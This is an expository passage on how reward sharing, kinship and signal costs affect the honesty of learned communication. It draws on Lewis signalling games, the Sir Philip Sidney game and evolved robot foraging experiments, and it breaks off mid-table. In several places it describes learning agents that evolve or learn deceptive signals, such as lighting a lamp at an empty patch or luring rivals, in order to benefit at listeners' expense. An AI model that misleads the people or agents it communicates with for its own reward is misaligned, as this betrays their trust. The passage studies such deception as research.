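# Team versus individual reward and the honesty of learned communication between agents

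## Signals, honesty and the levels at which reward is given

In learned communication, agents use signals whose meanings nobody fixed in advance. The agents may be robots, simulated animals or computer programs. They start with some means of signalling, such as a lamp or a few arbitrary symbols, and the signals acquire meaning through learning or evolution. Researchers in artificial intelligence call the subject emergent communication. Philosophers, economists and biologists have their own, older literature on signalling.

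Suppose an agent has just found food while others are searching nearby. The others can't see the food, but they can see the agent's lamp. The agent can light the lamp at the food and bring them over, leave the lamp dark, or light it somewhere else first and then eat undisturbed while the others search an empty patch.

Whether an agent learns to signal honestly about food depends partly on whose meals count towards its reward. An agent rewarded only for its own meals does worse when its signals attract a crowd, while one rewarded for everybody's meals may do better. But whether rewards are shared or separate doesn't fully determine whether agents tell the truth. For example, some agents that share all their rewards never learn to say anything useful.

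### Two ways of giving credit

In reinforcement learning, an agent has a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into probabilities of actions, including sending signals. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts the policy. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a common update rule, REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely if a positive reward followed it and less likely otherwise. Nobody tells the agent which signal would have been right. When the signals are discrete symbols, the task reward is typically all an agent has to learn from, and the agent treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. If a reward follows lighting the lamp, the agent becomes more likely to light it again, whatever the reason for the reward.

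In artificial evolution, each robot in a population has a genome, a string of characters that might set the connection strengths in the neural network between its sensors and motors. The experimenter lets the robots run, scores them, and fills the next generation with mutated copies of the highest-scoring robots' genomes. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* traces the idea to Alan Turing in the 1950s and dates the first experiments with autonomous robots to the early 1990s. No robot has to learn anything during its lifetime. The reward is descendants, and the experimenter has to decide whose score determines which genomes are copied.

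### The Lewis game

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest setting for signalling in 1969. Food lies to the left or to the right, with equal probability. A sender sees where it is and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and goes left or right. If the receiver finds the food, both players get 1; otherwise both get 0, so their interests coincide.

Without the signals the receiver can only guess, and both players average 0.5. With a working code they get 1 every time, so communication is worth exactly 0.5, as Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates. But a working code is only one of the things the players might do. Each has four possible rules, and *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* sets out the average payoff for every pairing:

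| Sender's rule | Receiver: 1 means left, 2 means right | Receiver: 1 means right, 2 means left | Receiver: always left | Receiver: always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 for left, 2 for right | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Signal 2 for left, 1 for right | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always signal 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always signal 2 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of rules in which neither player can gain by changing only their own rule. The two cells with a reward of 1 are equilibria and mirror images of each other. Nothing favours one code over the other, so two pairs of agents that learn separately may well end up with incompatible languages.

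The four cells in the bottom right corner are also equilibria. Suppose the sender always sends signal 1 and the receiver always goes left. The receiver gains nothing by responding to a signal that never changes, and the sender gains nothing by varying a signal that the receiver ignores. Both would have to change at once to do better. Theorists call this babbling, or pooling, because the sender sends the same signal in every state.

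Babbling is possible in far more than this one game. The signals here are cheap talk: they cost nothing to send, they don't bind the sender to any later action, and the listener can't check them. Payoffs never depend on the messages themselves. So every equilibrium of a game without a channel survives when someone adds one, with messages that mean nothing and listeners who ignore them. Garrido-Merchán draws a practical moral. A training run that ends with an unused channel has converged, only to the wrong equilibrium, and a bigger channel won't help. (When interests diverge there is a further problem, because senders may gain by misleading and listeners then have reason to stop attending. Crawford and Sobel's model of 1982 puts numbers on how much talk survives.)

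In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms examines how often agents get stuck without a working code when strategies that earn more leave more copies. With two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to a working code. Pooling populations exist, but they are fragile because a few mutants with a shared code do no worse than the natives when they meet natives, and better when they meet each other.

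If the food is on the left 90% of the time, a receiver that ignores signals and always goes left earns 0.9. A mutant that follows the signals of a population that signals at random earns 0.5 and dies out. Evolution then sometimes reaches a code and sometimes stays at pooling, where signals carry no information. A little random mutation makes evolution reach a code reliably again as long as the likelier state has a probability below roughly 0.78, assuming senders and receivers mutate at the same small rate. High stakes can have the same effect. Predators, for example, may be rare, but ignoring them is very harmful.

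With three states, the players can also end up with a partly successful system, in which the sender uses one signal for two different states and the players succeed two thirds of the time. This happened in 4.7% of simulation runs. Skyrms wrote in 1996 that the emergence of meaning was "a moral certainty", but he retracts that claim in this chapter.

One of his remedies depends on who meets whom, which can matter even when everyone already wants the same thing. If like tends to meet like, mutants with a code meet each other more often and benefit from it. When the two states had probabilities of 80% and 20%, sorting of about 0.45 was enough to break up the pooling population that best resists invasion, on a scale from 0 (random meetings) to 1 (each type meets only itself).

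### Whose score counts

Most games are less friendly than Lewis's, and there the allocation of credit starts to affect motives. Under individual reward, each agent learns from its own score alone. Under team reward, every member learns from the team's joint score. A single formula covers both, and everything in between:

$$R_i' = R_i + w\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Here $R_i$ is agent $i$'s own score, $R_i'$ is the reward it actually learns from, and $w$ is the sharing weight. At $w = 0$ the agent has individual reward. At $w = 1$ every agent's score counts equally, so all agents learn from the same sum.

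In the foraging example, suppose a patch yields 10 units to a lone forager but 12 to three foragers working together, or 4 each. The finder gets 10 by keeping quiet and $4 + 8w$ by lighting its lamp, so it does better by lighting the lamp once $w$ exceeds 0.75. If the patch instead yields 10 however many come, even a full team reward leaves the finder indifferent between silence and signalling, because the team's total is the same either way. A full team reward therefore removes the finder's reason to hide the food, but it gives the finder a reason to announce the food only if doing so increases the total.

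Papers write the formula in different ways, and the numbers need converting before anyone compares them:

- Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give an agent $(1-\alpha)$ times its own reward plus $\alpha$ times its partner's. Dividing by $(1-\alpha)$ changes the scale but not which policy is best, so the sharing weight is $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, and their "fully prosocial" agent, at $\alpha = 0.5$, has a weight of 1.
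- *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018) uses $\alpha R_A + \beta R_B$, with (1, 0) for a selfish agent and (1, 1) for a prosocial one.
- Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each of $n$ agents keep a share $s$ of its reward and split the rest evenly among the others. That makes the weight $(1-s)/(s(n-1))$, which reaches 1 when $s = 1/n$.

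The last conversion is easy to misjudge. In a group of seven, an agent that splits half its reward equally among the other six gives each of them only one sixth of the weight it gives itself.

When all agents receive the same team reward, each has trouble with credit assignment, which means working out whose action or message caused the reward. Willis and colleagues warn that this can produce "lazy" agents.

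In evolutionary experiments, the experimenter can also allocate credit across the population by choosing the level of selection. Individual selection ranks all the robots and copies the best ones, while group selection ranks groups and copies the members of the best groups. Under group selection, a robot that loses food by calling its groupmates can still leave descendants if its group ranks high enough. Under individual selection, robots compete for limited places in the next generation, so a robot benefits when its rivals eat less as well as when it eats more.

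Relatedness between robots matters as well as the scoring rule. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* explains that an individual's strategy evolves under inclusive fitness, which includes its help to relatives as well as its own survival. Robots selected individually can therefore evolve to help a listener that carries the same genes, much as if they had a positive sharing weight. Hamilton's rule, from biology, gives the condition for this. An experiment that changes both the level of selection and the robots' relatedness at the same time can't separate their effects.

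### Informative, honest, deceptive and suppressed signals

"Honest" has an everyday sense that fits a robot's lamp badly, so the terms need fixing.

A signal is informative if a listener can learn something from it about the world or the sender. Suppose a robot's lamp comes on whenever its wheels slow down, and robots slow down at food. The lamp is informative about food, even though it was never selected as a message.

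A signal is honest if its usual meaning to listeners matches what the sender has observed or intends. For example, if listeners take a lit lamp to mean "food here", an agent signals honestly when it lights its lamp where it thinks it has seen food. If the agent has mistaken poison for food, the signal is false but still honest.

A deceptive signal benefits the sender by leading listeners to a false belief or a bad action. For example, an agent lights its lamp at an empty patch, the others go there, and the agent eats alone elsewhere.

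An agent can suppress information by leaving its lamp dark when it finds food, which involves no false signal. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* describes simulated agents that reason about one another. Some senders suppressed information by making their actions less informative, and some deliberately conveyed wrong information. Receivers defended themselves by partly ignoring what they saw.

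A signal can be informative without being honest. If agents light their lamps only at poison and listeners approach lit lamps, the lamps are perfectly informative and thoroughly deceptive. Once the listeners learn to turn away, the same lamps become honest warnings, even though the senders haven't changed. Honesty in this sense depends on both the sender and its audience. Suppression also depends on the audience, because a dark lamp hides something only as long as listeners can't tell an agent that found nothing from one that is keeping quiet.

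### Testing whether a message does anything

Researchers look for statistical evidence that small neural networks are communicating, since they can't ask the networks what they meant. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) sorts this evidence into two kinds. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, and positive listening means that messages change what the listener does.

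A standard measure of positive signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

Speaker consistency is zero when message and action are independent, and it grows as the message reveals more about the action. Lowe and colleagues showed that this measure can be badly misleading. Two agents with individual rewards played a game whose payoffs changed at random every round. Both saw the payoffs and could send a symbol before acting. In the smallest version, with two actions each, speaker consistency was 0.202, well above the level for random messages, so one agent seemed to be announcing its moves.

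The researchers then trained agents while replacing every message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it. The original messages still correlated with the speaker's actions, with a speaker consistency of 0.198, although neither agent could have benefited from them. The correlation arose because a single network computed both the action and the message, so the internal differences between preparing to go left and preparing to go right also affected the message. With separate networks, speaker consistency fell to 0.028.

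To test listening, Lowe and colleagues changed the message while holding everything else constant, and checked whether the listener's action probabilities changed. They call this effect the causal influence of communication. In 89% of the smallest games, and nearly all of the largest, it was within 2% of the value for a message with no effect. Correlating one agent's messages with the other's actions is a poor substitute, because it misses listeners whose response depends on context. If the payoffs change each round, a listener that makes perfect use of a truthful announcement will go left half the time and right half the time after any given symbol, so the correlation averages to zero.

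Researchers now apply the same two-sided check to language models. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), language-model agents sent each other numbers before playing simple games. Receivers' decisions were associated with features of the numbers in roughly a third of the testable combinations of model, game and assigned personality. Random numbers in the same format did not affect decisions.

Researchers differ slightly on whether reward alone can show that agents are using a channel. Lowe and colleagues accept that if adding a channel raises reward, the agents are making some use of it, provided the comparison is between agents trained from scratch with and without the channel. Removing the channel after training proves little, since a network may fail on any input it has never met. Lazaridou and Baroni are more cautious, because the extra network capacity that comes with a channel might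 help learning without carrying any messages. The scrambled condition addresses this concern, since it keeps the capacity but destroys the content. In the smallest game, the agents scored 1.42 with scrambled messages and 1.43 with real ones.

Agents can earn a perfect score while understanding the same messages differently, even when the messages plainly matter. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) ran the two-state Lewis game 1,000 times with pairs of agents that took turns as sender and receiver and always got equal rewards. The sender couldn't see what the receiver did. Every pair learned to earn the maximum reward, but in about half of the interactions the receiver acted differently from how the sender would have acted on the same signal.

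Two agents can learn a different code for each direction of communication. For example, signal 1 can mean red when agent A sends it and green when agent B does, with each agent responding correctly to the other. This works until a third agent joins and hears the same signal from both with different meanings. After 10,000 more rounds, the enlarged groups still averaged 80% of the maximum reward, and the failures came from pairs that used different codes in each direction. When three agents all communicated with one another from the start, sender and receiver agreed 98% of the time.

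A good total can also hide problems other than crossed codes. *Can Standard MARL Metrics Distinguish Communicative from Strategic Action?* describes a foraging group in which one agent, the "Tyrant", can penalise the others at will. On the standard measures of multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), this group looked almost the same as a group of equals.

None of these measures detects a lie. An agent that goes left in some rounds and right in others, but always announces the opposite direction, has excellent speaker consistency, and a listener that believes it every time shows strong causal influence. To measure honesty, researchers must also compare what the sender observed or intended with how listeners usually interpret the signal. This is feasible in a game with food and a lamp, but much harder when the messages are English sentences.

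### Four views

One view is that shared interest keeps signals honest, because agents that gain from each other's success, through a common reward or common genes, have no motive to mislead. Another is that interests need only overlap in part, and that some honest communication survives a fair amount of conflict. Others think agents can still be rewarded individually, because signalling costs, rules against lying and listeners that learn whom to ignore can keep signals honest. A fourth view is that team reward may remove the motive to lie but still be too coarse to teach agents which messages are worth sending.

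## Kin selection and the case for shared interest

The cells of one body signal to each other constantly, through hormones and by direct contact. *Communication and Common Interest* treats their honesty as easy to explain, because sender and receiver have the same interests (though conflicts can arise even inside a body). Honesty between separate organisms is harder to explain, because a sender may gain by lying. Relatives fall somewhere between cells of one body and strangers, and biologists have worked out fairly exactly how much honesty their kinship supports.

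### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 W. D. Hamilton asked when a gene that makes its carrier help others can spread, even though helping costs the carrier offspring. His answer was that the recipient may carry the same gene. *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the condition as

$$rB \geq C$$

where $C$ is what the helper loses, $B$ is what the recipient gains, both counted in reproduction, and $r$ is their relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so giving up one offspring is worthwhile if a brother or sister has at least two more as a result. Clones have a relatedness of 1, and strangers 0.

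The rule applies to the forager that finds food worth 10 units alone, or 4 units each to three foragers working together. The finder gives up 6 units by lighting its lamp, and the other two gain 8 between them. Calling them over satisfies the rule if $8r$ exceeds 6, or $r > 0.75$. This is the same threshold as for the sharing weight, because relatedness multiplies the others' gain just as the sharing weight does.

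As a shortcut, biologists often give each individual an inclusive fitness, equal to its own payoff plus $r$ times its relative's payoff, and work out what the individual would do if it were trying to maximize this sum.

### The Sir Philip Sidney game

Sir Philip Sidney, a sixteenth-century English statesman, is supposed to have given his water to another soldier while wounded at Zutphen, saying that the other man needed it more. The biologist John Maynard Smith turned the story into a game in 1991, but his players help only when doing so increases their inclusive fitness. *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 1997) sets out the details.

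Two relatives, with relatedness $k$, both want the same drink of water. The donor has it, and giving it away lowers the donor's chance of survival by $d$. Getting the water raises the asker's chance of survival by $a$ if the asker is needy, and by a smaller amount $b$ if it is not. Only the asker knows whether it is needy. It can ask for the water, which lowers its fitness by $c$ whether or not the donor gives.

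A donor that gives to a needy relative loses $d$ and gets back $ka$ through the relative. It therefore wants to give to the needy if $ka > d$, and to refuse the others if $d > kb$. An asker that isn't needy and asks anyway gains $b$, pays $c$, and does $d$ worth of damage to a relative, which counts as $kd$ against its own inclusive fitness. It does better to keep quiet if $b < c + kd$. A needy asker still has to find asking worthwhile, which requires $a > c + kd$. Honest asking is stable when all of this holds at once:

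$$ka > d > kb \qquad \text{and} \qquad a > c + kd > b$$

Both halves apply Hamilton's rule. The donor does a favour by giving, and loses $d$. The asker also does a favour by keeping quiet, because it forgoes $b - c$ and saves its relative $d$.

For two siblings, $k = 0.5$. If $d = 0.3$ and $a = 0.8$, giving to a needy sibling returns $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ to the donor for a loss of 0.3, so the donor is willing to give.

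- If $b = 0.1$, a sibling that lies gains 0.1 and loses 0.15 through the donor. It keeps quiet even when asking is free, so free signals are honest.
- If $b = 0.4$, the donor still wants to refuse a sibling that isn't needy, since giving would return only 0.2. But the lie now gains 0.4 and loses 0.15, so it pays unless asking costs more than 0.25.
- If $k = 0$, the donor never gives, because it loses 0.3 and gets nothing back. There is nobody to persuade, so asking is pointless whatever it costs.

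The siblings disagree whenever the asker's gain from the water lies between $kd$ and $d/k$. In that range the asker wants the water and the donor would rather keep it. For siblings with $d = 0.3$, the range runs from 0.15 to 0.6. At $k = 0.9$ it shrinks to between 0.27 and 0.33, and at $k = 1$, the strongest theoretical case for shared interest, it disappears. Two clones both want the asker to have the water exactly when its gain is larger than the donor's loss, so the asker can't benefit from lying at any level of need, and no signalling cost or punishment is needed to keep it honest.

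However, agreement can also leave the players with nothing to communicate. With $b = 0.4$ and $d = 0.3$, a donor whose relatedness to the asker exceeds 0.75 wants to give the water to every asker, needy or not. Askers then have no reason to lie, but the donor has no use for their signals.

Bergstrom and Lachmann note that inclusive-fitness methods assume fitness effects add up, and show only that a population in which nearly everybody already signals honestly can resist a few deviants. They also note that these methods don't show that honest signaling would evolve in a population that starts with no signaling.

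### Handicaps and the price of honesty

When relatives disagree and kinship alone does not keep their signals honest, a signalling cost can, as the charge of 0.25 does in the example. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi made a much broader claim, now called the handicap principle, that signals between individuals with conflicting interests must be costly to be reliable. The usual example is a peacock's train, which only a male in good condition can sustain. According to *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, biologists disputed the idea until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model from which he concluded that any signal of quality has to be a handicap. Some experimental support for the role of costs comes from work with blue jays, in which honest signalling persisted when the cost of signalling was high and disappeared when it was low.

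One objection is that honest signalling can do more harm than good. In the example with $b = 0.4$, giving water to a needy sibling raises the donor's inclusive fitness by 0.1, the difference between 0.4 and 0.3. But asking lowers the sibling's fitness by 0.25, and half of that loss, 0.125, counts against the donor. The donor therefore has a net loss of 0.025 each time a needy sibling asks for the water and gets it.

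Without signals, a donor in this example can't tell which of its relatives are needy. By Bergstrom and Lachmann's formulas, it gives to all of them if more than half are needy and to none otherwise. If 60% are needy, the asker's inclusive fitness is 1.10 with signalling and 1.35 without it, and the donor's is 1.165 with signalling and 1.20 without it, so both would be better off if nobody ever asked. If only 20% are needy, the asker does better with signalling, but the donor still doesn't.

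Signal costs can become excessive because they must be high enough to deter liars, however rare liars are. If one asker in a thousand isn't needy, the other 999 must still each bear a signal cost of 0.25. The value of the information, however, depends on how common each type is, and it can shrink almost to nothing while the signal cost stays the same. The players can't easily abandon signalling, because a needy asker that stops looks exactly like one that needs nothing. Bergstrom and Lachmann also analysed a version in which the donor's and the asker's chances of survival without the water are each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In that version, both sides did worse with costly signals than when the donor had to guess whenever relatedness was below about 0.82, which covers most pairs of relatives in nature.

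The same analysis shows that the cost of honesty falls as kinship increases. The cost is proportional to the donor's potential loss multiplied by $1/k - k$. That factor is 3.75 for half-siblings ($k = 0.25$), 1.5 for full siblings, 0.21 at $k = 0.9$ and zero for clones. *One problem, too many solutions* reports that Nöldeke and Samuelson found a similar pattern in a model of chicks begging from their parents. In that model, the cost of honest begging is also proportional to the parent's loss, and the proportion depends only on relatedness.

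Another objection is that Zahavi's principle assumes more precision than signals need. Lachmann and Bergstrom (1998), in *Signalling among Relatives II. Beyond the Tower of Babel*, examined askers that could be desperate, needy or healthy, and found four stable systems for the same animals. In one, every type sends the same signal. In another, each type has its own. In the other two, the needy share a signal with either the desperate or the healthy. A system in which the desperate and the healthy share a signal while the needy have their own can't be stable. When types share a signal, signallers can lose much less fitness, because a rare type no longer determines how much everybody else loses.

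Kinship can even keep requests honest when asking does the asker no harm. Suppose that is the case, and that the asker's gain from the water is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, with $k = 0.5$ and $d = 0.2$. Askers want the water if they would gain more than 0.1, while a donor that could see their need would give only if they would gain more than 0.4. Everyone above 0.1 asks. Their average gain is 0.55, and half of that is more than 0.2, so the donor gives to all who ask. Neither side would benefit from changing its behavior. The request is honest, but it tells the donor only that this relative isn't among the least needy tenth. Adding a claim of desperation wouldn't help an asker, because every other asker would make the same claim. At $k = 0.35$, the donor's average benefit from granting the same request is only 0.19, less than the 0.2 it would lose, so it ignores the request.

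Bergstrom and Lachmann (1998), in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, used results on free signals to explain why begging seems to take nestling birds so little energy. *Cost, competition and information in communication between relatives* accepts that free signals can be stable, and sometimes more efficient than signals that reduce the sender's fitness, but finds that they carry relatively little information, particularly between distant relatives. The fully honest and fully informative signals of the simple game are therefore a rather special case, and partly related individuals may have to choose between free signals and precise ones.

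Shared interest doesn't rule out waste either. In the example with $b = 0.1$, asking is honest at any signal cost from 0 to 0.65. If donors respond only to a costly signal, needy askers have to send one. Lachmann and Bergstrom found such costly signalling systems even between individuals with identical interests.

The most damaging criticism of the handicap principle is that a cost that deters lying only has to fall on liars. In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom constructed equilibria with honest, cost-free signals for two standard models of costly signalling, including Grafen's, in which interests conflict. If asking cost 0.3 for the sibling that isn't needy and nothing for the one that is, neither would lie, so neither would bear the cost. Punishment of liars works on the same principle. The theory is therefore awkward to test on animals,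 as *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* explains, because the relevant cost might appear only if a well-fed chick begged as hard as a starving one, and well-fed chicks don't beg voluntarily. That study made nestlings beg harder and found no harm to their health, which is evidence against a large cost of begging for all chicks but doesn't rule out a cost of lying.

### Learning agents play the Sidney game

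Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, had reinforcement-learning agents play the game. Each agent used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. The asker could stay silent, send a weak signal at a cost of 0.25 or send a strong one at 0.75, and the donor could give or keep the water. An agent's reward was its inclusive fitness. Each pair played 500 rounds, the first 50 at random, and the researchers ran 1,000 pairs for each of three settings. With the learning parameters that worked best, the most common strategies were these:

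| Relatedness | Asker's gain if needy / if not | Donor's loss | Askers that learned never to signal | Donors' most common strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 / 0.8 | 0.8 | 83.3% | Always keep (97.1%) |
| 0.8 | 1 / 0.9 | 0.1 | 46.1% | Always give (94.6%) |
| 0.9 | 1 / 0.25 | 0.05 | 82.4% | Always give (48.2%) |

In the last setting, giving had a small benefit over keeping, and another 38.5% of donors learned to alternate between the two. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game offers no incentive for honest signalling, and that the donor usually either gives the water unasked or keeps it.

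The conclusion is too strong for the experiment. An asker was either needy in every round of a run or in none, so it never had a change in need to report. A donor also had no reason to treat needy and other askers differently in any of the three settings. In the first, giving to a needy relative returns 0.5 for a loss of 0.8, so the donor should always refuse. In the other two, even a relative that isn't needy gains enough to justify the gift, so the donor should always give. The condition $ka > d > kb$ therefore fails in all three settings, which leaves no reason to have a signal.

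The accompanying argument that asking is never worthwhile compares the asker's payoffs while holding the donor's action fixed. That comparison is bound to make asking look like a pure loss, since the only benefit of asking is that it may change what the donor does. The design is also odd, because the donor is supposed to move after seeing the signal, but each learner conditions only on both players' actions in the previous round. If that description is right, a donor can't respond to the request it has just received.

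The study shows, more narrowly, that agents counting a large part of each other's payoff can learn to help without any communication, much as Bergstrom and Lachmann's formulas predict, and that they learn this less reliably when the stakes are small. A test of honest signalling would need an asker whose need varies from round to round and a donor with a reason to distinguish high need from low. The siblings with $b = 0.1$ would suit such a test.

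### Populations that talk to family

In the Sidney game, the modeller sets relatedness in advance. In a real population, relatedness depends on who lives, breeds and communicates with whom, and simulations can include these patterns.

Ackley and Littman (1994), in *Altruism in the Evolution of Communication*, built a world in which speaking truthfully brought the speaker no benefit. They spread a large population over space, so individuals talked mostly to those they also bred with, and therefore mostly to family. Omri Tal's 1998 seminar notes on the paper describe a grid of 128 by 128 groups of eight individuals. All eight faced the same arrangement of food and predators, but each could see little of it alone. Without communication, the best possible score was −12.

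Communicators did evolve, but whether they lasted depended on migration. When individuals also moved between groups at random, groups that scored 26 or 58 by communicating appeared, then lost out to individuals of the −12 type that disrupted or misled them. When migration happened only through "festivals", where neighbouring groups met and the chance of placing a child in another group depended on score, groups scoring up to 142 emerged, and a single disruptive newcomer could generally no longer destroy them. The population took about 100,000 simulated days to settle. The evidence is thin, since each version ran only once or twice. Ackley and Littman also stress that honest signalling allows "information parasites" to survive by listening to others and returning nothing useful.

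They attribute the result to kin selection, but the design doesn't isolate its effect. Living in a grid changes both who is related to whom and who competes with whom, and festivals let successful groups export their members. Ezequiel Di Paolo analysed relatedness in a similar model in 1999 and concluded that kinship couldn't account for the whole effect of space.

Mirolli and Parisi, in *How can we explain the emergence of a language*, varied kinship directly. Their simulated organisms walked down a corridor of 11 cells to a mushroom that was either edible or poisonous, and couldn't tell which until they were next to it. A second organism beside the mushroom sent a signal. An honest signal saved the listener a wasted walk but didn't benefit the speaker. An organism that ignored signals could reach at most 55% of the maximum score.

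When speakers were drawn at random from the population of 100, honest signalling rose and collapsed in cycles. Organisms that had learned to tell mushrooms apart produced different signals for the two kinds as a by-product. Listeners began to rely on the signals, and scores rose. Speakers whose signals misled others then gained an advantage over their rivals, the signals deteriorated, and listeners stopped using them until the cycle began again. On average the population scored about 65%, only a little better than without signals.

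The researchers then raised the probability that the speaker was the listener's full sibling. At 1% nothing changed. Higher probabilities gave better signals and higher scores, and 10% worked almost as well as 100%. Speakers and listeners were more closely related than the 10% suggests, because some of the other speakers were half-siblings and many generations of selection had made the whole population genetically similar.

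Close kinship doesn't always produce good communication. In an experiment with simulated robot arms that Mirolli and Parisi describe, the speaker was always the listener's parent, yet good communication evolved in only 7 of 10 runs. Good communication can also evolve without kinship. Signals improved when the speaker disappeared after one message and the listener had to keep repeating it to itself as a reminder. Organisms then depended on their own signals, so they benefited from producing clear ones. Teaching had a similar effect. Young organisms that learned everything by imitating their parents picked up honest signalling along with useful foraging skills, and those that learned too little to signal well also foraged badly.

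### From relatedness to reward sharing

An agent with sharing weight $w$ learns from $R_i + wR_j$. An animal with relatedness $r$ behaves as if it were maximising $P_i + rP_j$. The formulas are the same, so the whole worked example also applies to learning agents. For two learners with a sharing weight of 0.5, as for the siblings, free honest requests are stable at $b = 0.1$ and unstable at $b = 0.4$.

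Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) applied this correspondence in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*. They gave each agent an artificial genotype, a short list of numbers, and added every other agent's reward to its own in proportion to the share of positions at which their lists matched. In one experiment, 64 Q-learners, one for each possible list of six binary numbers, played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can accept a cost to give the other a larger benefit. Agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them exceeded the ratio of cost to benefit, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Without the shared rewards, they all defected. The agents had no signals to send, so the experiment supports the rule for helping but does not test honesty.

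Genetic relatedness differs from overall similarity. Two random lists of binary numbers match at about half their positions, so a sharing weight based on similarity would be 0.5 even between strangers. A biologist would call their relatedness zero, because Hamilton's rule counts only gene sharing beyond what chance would produce. Mirolli and Parisi's population was genetically similar throughout, but communication still collapsed repeatedly because a mutant that misleads its neighbours does not share the misleading gene with them. A sharing weight based on overall similarity would have given that mutant an incentive to be honest that natural selection did not.

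A sharing weight is also set by an engineer, whereas relatedness follows from a population's history, differs from pair to pair and changes as families spread out. Relatives that stay close together often compete for the same food and the same places in the next generation, which can cancel part of the benefit of helping them. Two software agents with a high sharing weight needn't compete for anything. However, effects on different animals can all be measured in descendants, while two agents' rewards may be in different units. If one agent's reward is multiplied by ten, the same $w$ represents a different trade-off between them. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) addresses this problem in applying the rule to machines. It replaces reproduction with productivity and redefines relatedness in terms of the agents' tasks and goals.

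Copies of one neural network look like the perfect clones of kin selection theory, with a relatedness of 1, and the comparison holds well for evolved robots. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* notes that filling a swarm with clones turns a problem of many competing individuals into one of improving a single set of parameters. A mutation for deception appears in every clone at once, so the clones deceive one another and their total score falls. However, the method needs a central coordinator, so robots that must keep learning separately after deployment can't use it.

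The comparison with clones fails when copies of one network learn by reinforcement from individual rewards. Suppose the sender of a false signal gains 1 unit of reward and the listener loses 3. The sender's gain makes the network more likely to send false signals. The listener's loss makes it less likely to trust signals, but does not discourage it from sending false ones. The network therefore learns to lie and to distrust, even though lying lowers the total reward of its copies. Clones in nature avoid this because selection acts on the success of their genes across all the clones. Sharing parameters creates a common interest only if training also adds up the copies' rewards.

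Choosing whole teams for reproduction is the closest counterpart of group selection, and both resemble team reward in making the joint result count. But selection needs many teams that already differ, and large teams formed at random will have nearly the same average. Team reward can train a single team, since every member adjusts its own policy after each joint score. In nature, members of a group also keep competing with each other while the groups compete, so a parasite can spread inside a group that is doing well, as the −12 types did in Ackley and Littman's grid. An experimenter who copies only complete teams removes that internal competition.

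The two methods share a weakness. A free rider in a winning team leaves as many copies, or collects as much reward, as the member whose signals won the game. A team of clones has no separate free-riding genome to copy, which is why robot experiments have varied relatedness and the level of selection separately.

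## Robots evolved under individual and group selection

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, varied relatedness and the level of selection separately, in a task where a robot's lamp could help its companions but put the robot itself at a disadvantage. Three of these researchers then ran two follow-up experiments, one on what unrelated robots do with information that is against their interest to share, and the other on intermediate degrees of relatedness.

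### The arena and the four treatments

Ten robots start at random positions in a square arena with sides of 3 metres. Food stands near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both glow red, so a robot can see them from anywhere, but it can tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath, which is grey for food and black for poison. A trial lasts a minute, divided into 1,200 steps. A robot gains a point for each step at the food and loses a point for each step at the poison. It also has a ring of blue light, which it can use without losing points, and a camera that picks up blue light from all sides.

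A robot that attracts others to the food helps them, but there is room for only eight of the ten robots, and they sometimes push each other away. Crowding is the only disadvantage of revealing the location, because using the lamp does not itself affect the score.

Each robot's controller connects ten inputs directly to three outputs, two for the tracks and one for the lamp. A 240-bit genome sets the strengths of the 30 connections. All genomes start random, so the first generation of robots neither drives sensibly nor signals anything in particular.

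Each population had 100 colonies of ten robots and evolved for 500 generations in a physics simulation. In two of the four treatments, the robots in a colony were clones (relatedness 1). In the other two, they were unrelated and grouped at random (relatedness 0). Under individual selection, the best 200 of the 1,000 robots became parents. Under group selection, every robot in the best 20 colonies became a parent, regardless of how well it had foraged. Floreano and colleagues ran each treatment 20 times with working lamps and 20 times with the lamps disabled to measure how much signalling affected foraging performance.

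Individual selection still has an effect when all ten robots are clones. The clones start in different places and get different scores, and a genome whose copies often score well gets more of them into the pool of parents.

Signalling raised scores in three of the four treatments. The percentages in this table come from Mitri (2009), in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments:

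| Colony | Selection | Score without lamps | Change with lamps | Where robots lit up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Group | Highest | +14.1% | At the food in some runs, at the poison in others |
| Clones | Individual | Middle | +16.7% | The same, but with weak poison signals |
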